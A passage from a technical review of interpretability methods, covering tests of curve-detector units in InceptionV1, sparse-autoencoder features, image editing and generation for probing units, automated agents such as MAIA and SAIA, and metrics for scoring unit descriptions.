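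That experiment doesn't show that the curve visualizations mislead anyone, because its units came from branches of the network other than the one that contains most of the curve units, and a curve may be easier to recognise than what a typical unit detects. But together with the deceptive visualizations that Geirhos and colleagues engineered, the result is a reason not to treat a visualization as a completed causal test when drawn stimuli are so easy to make.

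### Why the heatmap is a triangle

The active region of the heatmap is roughly triangular. It is narrow at the top, where the curves are nearly straight, and widens towards the tighter curves at the bottom. This shape follows from the geometry of arcs, and need not mean that the unit is less selective about the orientation of tight curves. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 100 pixels long turns through 29° at a radius of 200 pixels, 95° at a radius of 60 and 191° at a radius of 30. A tight arc therefore contains a stretch at the preferred orientation over a wide range of rotations, while a nearly straight one has to line up almost exactly. In the extreme case of a full circle, rotation changes nothing, so a tuning curve for its orientation would be flat however selective the unit was.

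The triangle also contains thin streaks of high and low activation side by side. Changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see move the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that curve detectors are fragile, and they saw the same problem as early as the network's second layer. They expect that changing pixels freely, instead of only a drawn curve's orientation and radius, would reveal worse failures.

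The wisps, or streaks in the unit's responses, can mislead anyone who copies the method. If an experimenter draws one curve every 15°, one curve may land on a streak and the next beside it, giving the tuning curve a peak or dip that means little. Drawing many slightly shifted copies at each orientation and reporting the mean and spread of the responses would help. It would also show how much of the effect comes from how a thin line falls on the pixel grid.

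The researchers also varied the fill and colour of the shapes and found, as they had with the photographs, that these properties matter little. Together with the unit's wide tolerance for radius, this is good evidence that its orientation preference is general. The strength of the response does depend on cosmetic details to some extent, since the units respond more strongly to a change of colour across the curve and to short perpendicular lines, which the researchers call combing. Combing appears in curve units from many models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and nobody knows why. One suggestion is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Another is that the lines are a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. If the first suggestion is right, clocks may have helped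 to shape the unit during training even though it doesn't detect them.

### From angles to curves

Curve units also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. They might still be curve detectors, since a straight edge is in a sense a curve of infinite radius. It is also possible that they respond to almost any shape with the right orientation, and that curves are just the shape the researchers happened to draw.

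They tested this with angles, which are good hard negatives because an angle changes direction like a curve, but at a single point. They varied the angles along the same two axes as the curves. The heatmap showed two separate lines instead of a filled triangle. Along each line, one arm of the angle lies on the tangent of the preferred curve. The lines meet where the angle most resembles that curve, and activation is highest there. The weights predict this, because a unit that responds to pieces of tangent all along a curve will respond to some of them in a single well-placed arm.

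The researchers then drew a series of shapes that change gradually from an angle into a curve. As the shapes became rounder, the peak activation rose and the gap between the two lines filled in until the triangle reappeared.

This is the most convincing experiment in the study. The peak rose with each step in rounding the corner, but it would have changed little if only orientation mattered. An accidental feature of the drawings could much more easily explain a single difference between "curve" and "angle" than an increase at every step. Still, the experiment rules out only one family of alternatives, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't systematically draw every possible shape.

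### Gaps in the family

To compare all the curve units in a layer, Cammarata and colleagues wrapped the tuning curve around a circle. In this radial tuning curve, direction from the centre gives the drawn curve's orientation, and distance from the centre gives the activation in standard deviations. Each unit appears as a petal, and the whole family fits in one small plot. The plot gives only one value per orientation and leaves out the drawn curve's radius.

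InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, of which 3b is the third. In the first two, many units also respond, more weakly, to curves rotated 180° from the orientation they prefer. The researchers call these weaker responses echoes. The echoes are gone by 3b, so the later units are better at distinguishing a curve from the same curve turned upside down.

The plot for 3b also has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no curve unit responds strongly. These gaps are a problem for the claim that the units collectively span all orientations. The researchers point out that 3b also contains "double curve" units, which each respond to two orientations and help to fill the gaps. With these included, the layer may span all orientations, but the ten curve units alone do not. This explanation also relies on units with two preferred stimuli, while the claim of purity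 denies that curve detectors have more than one.

### Unit 4a:406

In the next layer, 4a, unit 4a:406 responds to photographs of the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions than as a detector for upward-facing curves. Drawn curves had misled the researchers, because the unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles.

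The drawings varied the orientation and radius of a single arc, and "upward-facing curve" was the best description available within that set. A tilted circular rim looks like an ellipse, which has curves on all sides, so the two extra peaks may have come from other parts of the rim. The study doesn't test this, but drawing ellipses of different widths, with and without the sides of a cup below them, could. Unit 113 in AlexNet is a similar case, because photographs contradicted a description that had fitted the artificial shapes well.

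Cammarata and colleagues use the unit to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be. Layer 4a lies between layers that respond to abstract shapes and layers that respond to objects, so researchers have to choose which terms to use for the unit. But they can test part of the disagreement. If a bare ellipse activates the unit as strongly as a photographed cup, "tilted circle" is the better description, but if the activation depends on the cup's sides or shading, "cup" is better.

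The evidence that the ten units in 3b are pure comes from the labelled photographs and the weights, since drawings alone can't establish purity here either. Both kinds of evidence leave some of the units' behaviour unexplained.

### Hand-built curve units

In a follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the drawn curves to test an account of how the units work. They built a small network, set its weights by hand based on what they had learned about InceptionV1, and showed the same curves to both sets of units. The hand-built units responded approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations.

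Building copies of the units from the proposed mechanism is a demanding test of that mechanism, because a description that left out an essential step would probably produce units with the wrong tuning. It is weaker evidence that the original units detect only curves. The builders put in only what they understood, so the copies would lack any unknown second function, and a comparison on drawn curves wouldn't reveal its absence. Comparing the copies with the originals on random photographs would be more informative, especially on the photographs where they disagree most.

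### Filling the gaps with SAE features

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that the gaps came from studying single neurons. If the network spreads some features over several neurons, a missing curve detector might exist as a combination of neurons. She trained sparse autoencoders on a total of 5 billion activations from the early layers and measured how the resulting features responded to the same drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps, filling several of the empty places in the radial plot.

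She also examined 3b:359, a double curve neuron. It decomposed mainly into three features, two for single curves and one for the same double curve. The double curve feature looked like a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two separate curve features, although the double curve feature did not disappear.

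It is not very surprising that an SAE feature can fill a gap between neurons' tuning curves, because the feature takes a weighted sum of many neurons' activations and passes it through a ReLU. If the tuning curves on either side of the gap overlap enough, their sum peaks in the middle, and a threshold removes the rest. The result shows that training produced such combinations even though its objective did not specify curves. Gorton presents her findings as examples from an early report, not as a systematic survey.

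Her paper reports that a popular software version of InceptionV1 had small errors in one normalisation step. These significantly changed the network's behaviour, and she had to correct them before comparing her results with the originals. She had also trained the autoencoder for 3b on only one branch of the layer, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features spread across branches, and that even the most concentrated has only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she used. The curve features she found are still valid, but there may be others that she couldn't find using a single branch.

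### One curve feature or many

Curve units also appear in models other than InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues saw them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though they called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches and processes the patches together. In its second layer, each curve feature from a sparse autoencoder responds to drawn curves at one particular angle, and together the features cover all angles. One corner feature in the same network activates only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, and not when the same corner falls across several patches. Testing a vision transformer therefore also requires drawing the stimulus at several positions, since a single position could miss such a feature.

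In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, returned to InceptionV1 and argued that both the neurons and the SAE features give a fragmented view of one continuous feature. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can represent a feature only as a single direction, so it splits curves into separate features that each cover a narrow range of orientations. Their alternative groups directions into blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole. When they showed the network drawn curves at all orientations, one 16-dimensional block stayed active throughout, and its output traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

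Fel and colleagues split this loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, which they think explains why some curve neurons respond to both. To check that the higher harmonics weren't noise, they fed the block a pure first harmonic plus random noise of matched strength. The second and third harmonics then accounted for only 0.04% of the variance each.

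The check rules out noise, but not a family of separate curve detectors. A bell-shaped tuning curve always contains higher harmonics because it isn't a sine wave. If every unit in a family has the same Gaussian tuning curve with width σ in radians, the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to exp(−ω²σ²). With a width of 20°, the first four harmonics hold 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variance. Fel and colleagues measured 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% in the layer's raw response to the drawn curves, before the block processed it. Ten or twenty ordinary curve detectors would therefore produce much the same harmonics as one continuous feature.

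They also argue that blocks of two to four dimensions describe a network's activations in fewer bits than single directions do, but they showed this for a different vision model, DINOv3. For InceptionV1, the two descriptions account for the same activations on the same drawn curves, so drawing more curves is unlikely to decide between them. Testing whether later layers use the orientation as a whole or particular curve detectors might do so.

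## Generating and editing photographs to test a unit

A program can draw a curve from an orientation and a radius, but no short formula produces a bow tie or a forest background. To test whether a unit responds to one of these, an experimenter needs photographs or generated images that resemble them. The experimenter can cover parts of an image, paste something into it, generate a new image from a written prompt, or have an editing model change one thing in an existing one. Any of these methods can change more than the intended concept or fail to change it, so the experimenter has to check the image as well as the activation.

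### Covering and removing parts of an image

Occlusion starts from an image that activates the unit and maps the regions where covering the image changes the activation a lot. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied it to two networks with the same design, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise 205 types of scene. For each unit, they took the highest-activating images from a set of 200,000. They covered part of each image with a random patch 11 pixels wide and moved the patch three pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 copies of each image. They then centred each map on the place where the unit responded most and averaged the maps to estimate the area the unit actually uses. In a late layer of the scene network with receptive fields 195 pixels wide, that area averaged about 72 pixels wide.

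Occlusion can show that a unit responds to something at a man's neck instead of his face, but not whether the shape, colour or fabric matters, because the patch hides all of them at once. The patch also adds edges of its own. Occlusion is most misleading when a photograph contains redundant features. Suppose there are two bow ties, the unit's activation is 80 at the first and 78 at the second, and the experimenter records the maximum. Covering the first tie lowers the maximum to 78 and covering the second leaves it at 80, so neither tie appears to matter in the occlusion map. Covering both at once would reveal the mistake.

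Simplification goes further by removing material repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues divided an image into segments, removed the one whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene category, and repeated this until the network misclassified the image. When they used objects outlined by people as the segments, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. These figures describe the scene network's output, not any single unit, but the same procedure works on a unit if the experimenter tracks its activation and stops when the unit no longer responds. Zhou and colleagues note that the neuroscientist Tanaka used a similar procedure in 1993 on cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system.

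The result can depend on the order of removal. If either a bow tie or a stiff collar is enough to activate the unit, removing the collar first barely lowers the activation, and the tie then appears necessary. Removing the tie first would show that it isn't. The remaining fragment is also an unusual image, and the unit may respond differently to a bow tie on a blank background than to one on a person.

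### Pasting an object in

An insertion test can paste a cut-out object into a photograph that lacks it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used descriptions of units in ResNet-18, a network trained to classify scenes, to design edits that changed its predictions. One unit that contributed strongly to the category "clean room" also seemed to detect ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake, so it was probably specific to the network they studied. Another unit responded to water that wasn't blue and contributed to "swimming hole", but here the edit carried over better, and turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in many of the networks.

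Mu and Andreas report the predictions but not the units' activations, so the igloo may have changed the prediction through the unit they targeted or through others. Recording the unit's activation before and after pasting would test the description directly.

A pasted object usually has sharp edges, the wrong lighting and an arbitrary size. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of their cut-outs and found that the original prediction generally did not change if the cut-out was too small. Above that size, the igloo edit worked quite reliably, but an edit meant to turn a street into a fire escape was less reliable. Pasting the object at several sizes is therefore worthwhile. The experimenter can also paste plain cloth with the same outline in the same place to check whether the pasting itself raises the activation.

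### Generating images from a prompt

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. Its main advantage is that it can combine things that rarely occur together. If a unit's top images all show men in suits and bow ties, the experimenter can request a dog in a bow tie, a man in a suit without a bow tie, and a dog without a bow tie. This gives the same two-by-two design as the clocks and curves. Each cell again needs many images.

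The image generator may reintroduce the correlation that the experiment was meant to remove. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, found that their generator almost always produced a man when the prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie". A comparison between people with and without ties could then partly be a comparison between men and women. Specifying the person's gender in every prompt helps, as does counting what the images actually contain.

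Generated images can also give the wrong size for an effect. Li and colleagues tested whether YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On generated images, its average score was 0.54 with the crosswalk and 0.33 without. On real photographs, the scores were 0.49 and 0.07, a gap twice as large. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a classroom background raised the score for "teacher" by 0.05 on generated images but by only 0.02 on real ones. Both effects had the same direction on real photographs, so the dependencies found with generated images were real.

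### Editing on instruction

An editing model takes an image and a written instruction, such as "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt", and returns an edited version. Of the four operations, this one gives the best comparison when it works, because the wearer, the pose and the background stay nearly the same.

Editing a photograph by text instruction often fails. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, used InstructPix2Pix, an editor that had trouble with instructions that located a change relative to other objects, and with unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. They told their system to write "replace" instead of "remove", which prevented some of the failures, likely because "remove the bow tie" doesn't specify what should appear in its place.

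Replacing part of a photograph removes one thing and inserts another, and either change can affect the unit. If a plain shirt replaces a bow tie and plain shirts happen to suppress the unit, the activation will drop even if the bow tie had no effect. Using several replacements, such as an open collar, a scarf and a beard, makes a wrong conclusion less likely.

### Comparing the original with the edited image

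The natural way to measure an edit's effect is the change in activation between each original photograph and its edited version. Suppose an experimenter makes two edited versions of each of five photographs that activate a unit thought to respond to bow ties. One version replaces the bow tie with an open collar. The other is a sham edit, which changes about as much of the image but keeps the concept, here by replacing the bow tie with one of a different colour and pattern. The activations are illustrative.

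| Photograph | Original | Open collar | Different bow tie (sham) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 35 | 72 |
| B | 62 | 20 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 12 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 21 |
| E | 58 | 50 | 49 |

Activations for the original photographs range from 30 to 80 for reasons unrelated to the edit. Subtracting within each row removes most of this variation, whereas comparing the originals with five unrelated photographs of open collars would mix it into the result. The open collar lowers the activation by 30.8 on average and the sham edit lowers it by 7.6, so the difference of 23.2 is the better estimate of the bow tie's contribution.

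Without the sham edit, the experimenter would have attributed the whole 30.8 to the bow tie. Editing models tend to redraw the entire image, which can soften textures and shift colours far from the tie. The streaks in the curve detectors' heatmap show that a unit can react to changes a person barely sees. The sham edit should match the real one in size because larger changes usually disturb more. To check the match, the experimenter can compare the area changed and the average squared difference between pixels. A large drop after the sham edit could come from the disturbance itself or from the unit responding more strongly to the original tie's colour. A second sham edit elsewhere in the receptive field, such as one to a pocket handkerchief, would help to distinguish these causes.

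Photograph E doesn't fit the hypothesis. The editor may have left the tie in place, or something else in the picture may activate the unit. Somebody who hasn't seen the activations should decide whether the edit worked, because an experimenter who drops E for its high activation may be discarding evidence against the hypothesis. The activation for photograph D starts at 30, so after a ReLU it can't fall by the 45 that A loses, and comparing pre-activations would be fairer. Ten edits of photograph A would not replace the other four photographs, since they would only show what matters in A.

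### Letting the unit choose the edit

In all of these tests, the experimenter chooses an edit that changes a particular concept before looking at the activation, so the hypothesis can fail. Other methods search for whatever change raises or lowers the activation and leave a person to interpret it. A rise in activation is then no evidence for any hypothesis, because the search selected the change for that effect.

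Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, make edits of this kind with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They first find settings that make the model reproduce a real photograph x₀. They then adjust those settings to produce an image x that maximises, in simplified form,

a(x) − w · ‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

where a(x) is the unit's activation, S is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, and w sets how strongly the method penalises changes to the object. The background can change freely. To lower the activation, they reverse the sign of the first term. Because the diffusion model tends to produce realistic images, the result is easier to interpret than one from an optimiser that adjusts pixels directly.

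They applied this to units in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier that earlier researchers had marked as responding to backgrounds. Raising the activation of a unit linked to the category "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Edits for a unit linked to "prairie chicken" added and removed dry grass. The classifier's confidence in the category also changed dramatically, although the animal itself hardly changed. Part of that change in confidence is expected, because a last-layer unit feeds directly into the category's score, but the result does show that the background can affect the classification.

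"Sand" is still a person's interpretation of the difference between two pictures, and the edit may also have changed the brightness or texture. To test whether the unit responds to sand, an experimenter would take new photographs of crabs, replace the sand with something of similar brightness and grain, and only then measure the unit's response.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change an SAE feature inside a vision model and then turn the altered activations back into an image. If h is the model's internal vector for one patch of the image, z the feature's activation there and w the feature's learned direction, the edited vector is

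h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

The factor γ scales the feature's contribution, so 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder then reconstructs the picture. For one feature, the images that activated it most suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to the bird being in flight. Amplifying the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggested that it responded to colour.

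To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues asked a language model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. For bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3, the language model was right 73.0% of the time when given images with high and low activations, and 74.8% when also given the reconstructions. Adding reconstructions raised accuracy in seven of eight such comparisons, but only slightly. Adding the low-activation images had helped more, raising accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%.

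The reconstructions are imperfect evidence even about the features they come from. The responses of single-patch features moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Gu and colleagues used combinations of patch features to edit features of the token that summarises the whole image, and those responses moved as intended 87.0% of the time. For the whole-image features, they measured changes against an unedited reconstruction, so the decoder's own errors didn't count as effects. This is the closest thing to a sham edit in this line of work, but it doesn't control for the size of the change, which would require an equally large edit in an unrelated direction.

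### MAIA

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues automated the whole process with MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model. The models MAIA used are now several generations old, but later agents copied its design, and its evaluation exposed problems that still matter.

MAIA usually began by requesting the 15 ImageNet images that activated a unit most, with the most active regions highlighted. It listed hypotheses and wrote short Python programs to test them. The programs could generate images with Stable Diffusion, edit images with InstructPix2Pix, and measure the unit's maximum activation on each image. MAIA could also use a new instance of GPT-4V, which was not given the hypotheses, to describe the highlighted regions. It revised its list after each experiment and finished with a description and a short label.

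In the bow-tie experiment, MAIA generated images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties. If the unit responds to dressed-up animals rather than to bow ties in general, it should respond less to the child. Replacing the tie with a plain shirt on the same wearer tests whether the tie matters. In another experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse, an image that a dataset of photographs is very unlikely to contain. In the published interface, the editing function generated an image from a prompt and then edited it, so MAIA was editing its own generated images rather than the photographs that had suggested the hypothesis.

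#### Units in real networks

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three models: ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image encoder. They compared it with MILAN, an earlier model that labels a unit from its top images without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the units. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and as many as 39 for harder units.

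For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. Each unit had three descriptions, which made 42 prompts. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. The table gives the average activations on the resulting images, with the best-fitting prompts first.

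| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

(The paper prints 0.54 for MAIA's neutral images on DINO, but its own figures for the separate layers, weighted by the number of units in each, average −0.22.)

MAIA's descriptions predicted activation better than MILAN's in all three models and nearly as well as the experts' in two, although the experts' averages cover fewer units. These averages combine layers with very different results. In the earliest CLIP layer tested, images that fitted MAIA's descriptions produced an activation of 2.10, compared with 2.07 for neutral images. Images that fitted the experts' descriptions produced less activation than neutral ones, at 1.65 compared with 2.15. Units this early probably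 respond to edges and textures that appear in almost any photograph, and drawn stimuli are better for testing them.

The score mainly ranks the three methods, as Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge, because all the test images come from the descriptions under comparison. If a unit responds to bow ties and also to cats' ears, and all three descriptions mention only bow ties, no prompt asks for a cat. All three will score well and nobody will learn about the ears. (The CoSy benchmark also scores descriptions with generated images.)

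#### Artificial neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons. Each combined two existing vision models that find and outline whatever a text prompt names. The neuron's activation was the first model's confidence that the concept was present. Some neurons responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as a dog or a musical instrument, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash.

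Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human experts' in 53%, and preferred the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. On these neurons, MAIA therefore did clearly better than MILAN, which labels top images alone, and about as well as the experts.

In a forced choice, a wrong description can be chosen because the alternatives are worse. The artificial neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones, because each responds to something that has a name and that a detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that these neurons couldn't imitate a unit that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

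In a more practical test that did not use descriptions, the researchers trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against one type of background, such as jungle or snow. MAIA then examined 50 of the classifier's units by generating images of the breeds in different settings, and judged that 22 responded to a single breed regardless of background. A new classifier using only those 22 units was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. This is good evidence that the experiments distinguished units that respond to dogs from units that respond to backgrounds. The conditions were favourable, though, because an earlier version of MAIA's image generator had produced the whole dataset.

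#### Which tools mattered

Rott Shaham and colleagues also limited the agent to top images alone or to generated images alone. Neither version matched the full system on average, which suggests that the top images are useful for forming hypotheses and the generated ones for correcting them. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, often helped. For CLIP units, the average activation on best-fitting images was 2.34 with top images only, 3.62 with Stable Diffusion and 4.34 with DALL-E 3. But for DINO units, it was slightly lower with DALL-E 3 (1.88) than with Stable Diffusion (1.98).

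#### Where it went wrong

Some of MAIA's failures came from its tools. When the generator applied a colour to the wrong object or the editor didn't make the requested change, MAIA sometimes assumed the image was correct and reached the wrong conclusion. Checking each image against its prompt would have caught many of these cases.

Other errors came from MAIA's reasoning. In one experiment, it generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than any of the top photographs had, then stopped testing and gave a description specific to that one image. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and warn that MAIA also drew conclusions from small samples and needed a person to supervise it. They may have made the bias worse by instructing MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new activations were higher than in earlier experiments. Under that rule, MAIA had no reason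 to revise a hypothesis when an image that should have activated the unit didn't, even though that is often the most informative result.

### Agents after MAIA

Li and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, addressed this weakness in 2025 with an agent called SAIA. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for images that should score high and others that should score low. If the two groups' average scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA has to explain the failures and start another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. SAIA can also edit existing photographs, including the top-scoring ones. Researchers have run comparable loops on neurons in monkeys.

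SAIA studies the output of a whole model, such as its score for "vase", rather than a hidden unit. Li and colleagues tested it on 130 artificial models with a known dependency, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the improvement didn't come only from more attempts.

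The difference was largest when a model depended on two properties. For five models that required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both properties in four cases, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. For five models that needed only one of the two, SAIA found both in one case and the MAIA-style agent in none. An agent that has found one sufficient cause can already make good predictions, so it has little reason to look for another. The same problem of purity arose with the curve detectors, and repeatedly testing the same hypothesis doesn't solve it.

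Li and colleagues also tested SAIA with a faulty image generator by blanking half of the prompts SAIA sent to it, which produced images unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, and often responded by ignoring the bad images or editing a real photograph instead. It did less well on dependencies that contradicted stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. The researchers suspect that the language model's priors limited which hypotheses it considered.

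The computation required is another obstacle, since a sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features and each needs many generated images. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, avoid most of this computation by first selecting the features that a particular classification task needs. From a dictionary of 8,192 features, they kept between 34 and 447 on average, depending on the dataset, and had MAIA name only those. MAIA named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but it also activated for images that probably showed chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues concluded that the name was too specific, and they recommend that a person check each name. Replacing the nozzle with a chainsaw handle in the same photographs would have been a good test of that name.

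## Scoring a hypothesis against measured activations

After running the test inputs through the network, the experimenter has two lists: the unit's activation on each input, and whether each input contains the supposed concept. A score reduces these lists to one number, which can depend heavily on the formula used. If a feature activates for every fuel nozzle and also for chainsaw handles, one common formula gives the description "fuel nozzle" a perfect score while another gives it a poor one.

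### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose ten sentences test the hypothesis that a language-model unit responds to cooking. The activations are illustrative.

| Sentence | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About cooking | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Activation | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest scores need a threshold. If only activations above 5 count, the unit is active on A, B and C. A and B are about cooking and C isn't, and the unit misses two cooking sentences, D and G. With the unit as a detector of cooking, the scores are:

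precision = both / (both + active only) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

recall = both / (both + concept only) = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.50

F1 = 2 · both / (2 · both + active only + concept only) = 4 / 7 = 0.57

Here "both" is the number of sentences that are about cooking and activate the unit. Precision is the share of activating sentences that are about the concept, and recall is the share of sentences about the concept that activate the unit.

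We can also treat the description as the predictor and the unit's activity as the truth. "Cooking" then predicts activity on A, B, D and G and is right about two of the four, so precision is 0.50. It covers two of the three active sentences, so recall is 0.67. The values of precision and recall are swapped from the first framing, and F1 is unchanged. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this second framing to put 19 existing evaluation methods into one notation. In its terms, asking people whether a description fits the top-activating images measures only recall. Zhou and colleagues, who did this for scene networks, called the same quantity precision. Readers therefore need to know which framing a paper uses to interpret the precision it reports. Below, precision and recall treat the unit as the detector unless stated otherwise.

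Either number alone can favour a wrong description. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that activates only for pets.

| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

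"Pet" ties with "animal" in the first column and with "dog" in the second. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU score. IoU always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1.

### Scores that use the whole range

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold on the activations. The curve plots the share of concept inputs above each possible threshold against the share of other inputs above it. The area equals the chance that a random concept input activates the unit more than a random other input, with half credit for ties:

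AUC = (pairs in which the concept input is higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

The ten sentences make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each win all six of theirs, D wins five, and G ties three and loses three. The AUC is 18.5 / 24 = 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The Gini coefficient rescales it so that chance is 0:

Gini = 2 · AUC − 1 = 0.54

The handling of ties matters for SAE features because they are zero on most inputs. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes the absolute value of the Gini coefficient, so a unit whose activation drops when the concept is present also scores well. The paper's printed formula counts ties as zero. Implemented as written, it gives a dead feature, with zero activation everywhere, an AUC of 0 and therefore a perfect absolute Gini of 1. Counting each tie as one half gives the same feature an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini of 0.

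Average precision moves the threshold down from the highest activation and weights the precision p at each step by the gain in recall r:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

Precision is 1 when A and B are included and 3/4 when D is added. G ties with H, I and J, so it is included only when all ten sentences are, and precision is then 4/10. Each of the four cooking sentences adds a quarter to recall, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.79. The expected average precision of a random ranking is roughly the share of inputs that contain the concept, here 0.4. An average precision of 0.3 can therefore be excellent for a rare concept but worse than chance for a common one.

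Cohen's d measures how far apart the two groups are, in units of their typical spread:

d = (mean with concept − mean without) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1) · s₁² + (n₂ − 1) · s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

The means are 5 and 1.5 and the pooled standard deviation s is 3.03, so d is 1.15. This measure suits tests that insert a word into a text to see how much the activation shifts, but one outlier can distort it. If A's activation were 90 instead of 9, AUC and average precision would not change, but d would drop to 0.89 because s would grow proportionally more than the difference between the means.

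Some evaluations ignore the size of the difference in activation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) accepts a description if the feature's mean activation is higher on five generated texts that should activate it than on five neutral ones. A description unrelated to the feature would pass about half the time, unless both means were zero.

Pearson correlation compares the activations a with labels c, coded 1 for cooking and 0 otherwise:

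r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (cᵢ − c̄)²]

The ten sentences give 0.53. The labels can also be graded predictions of the activation instead of ones and zeros.

### One number per text

The table has one activation per sentence, but a unit in a language model has one per token. Taking the maximum over tokens discards where the unit activated and how often. A unit that activates on "simmer" and one that activates on the full stop at the end of the sentence can get the same value.

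A text's maximum activation also depends on its length. Suppose a unit fires at random on 1% of tokens. It will fire at least once in 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47% of 64-token texts, but in only 10% of 10-token texts. If the concept texts are longer than the controls, the unit will seem to detect the concept even though it fires at random.

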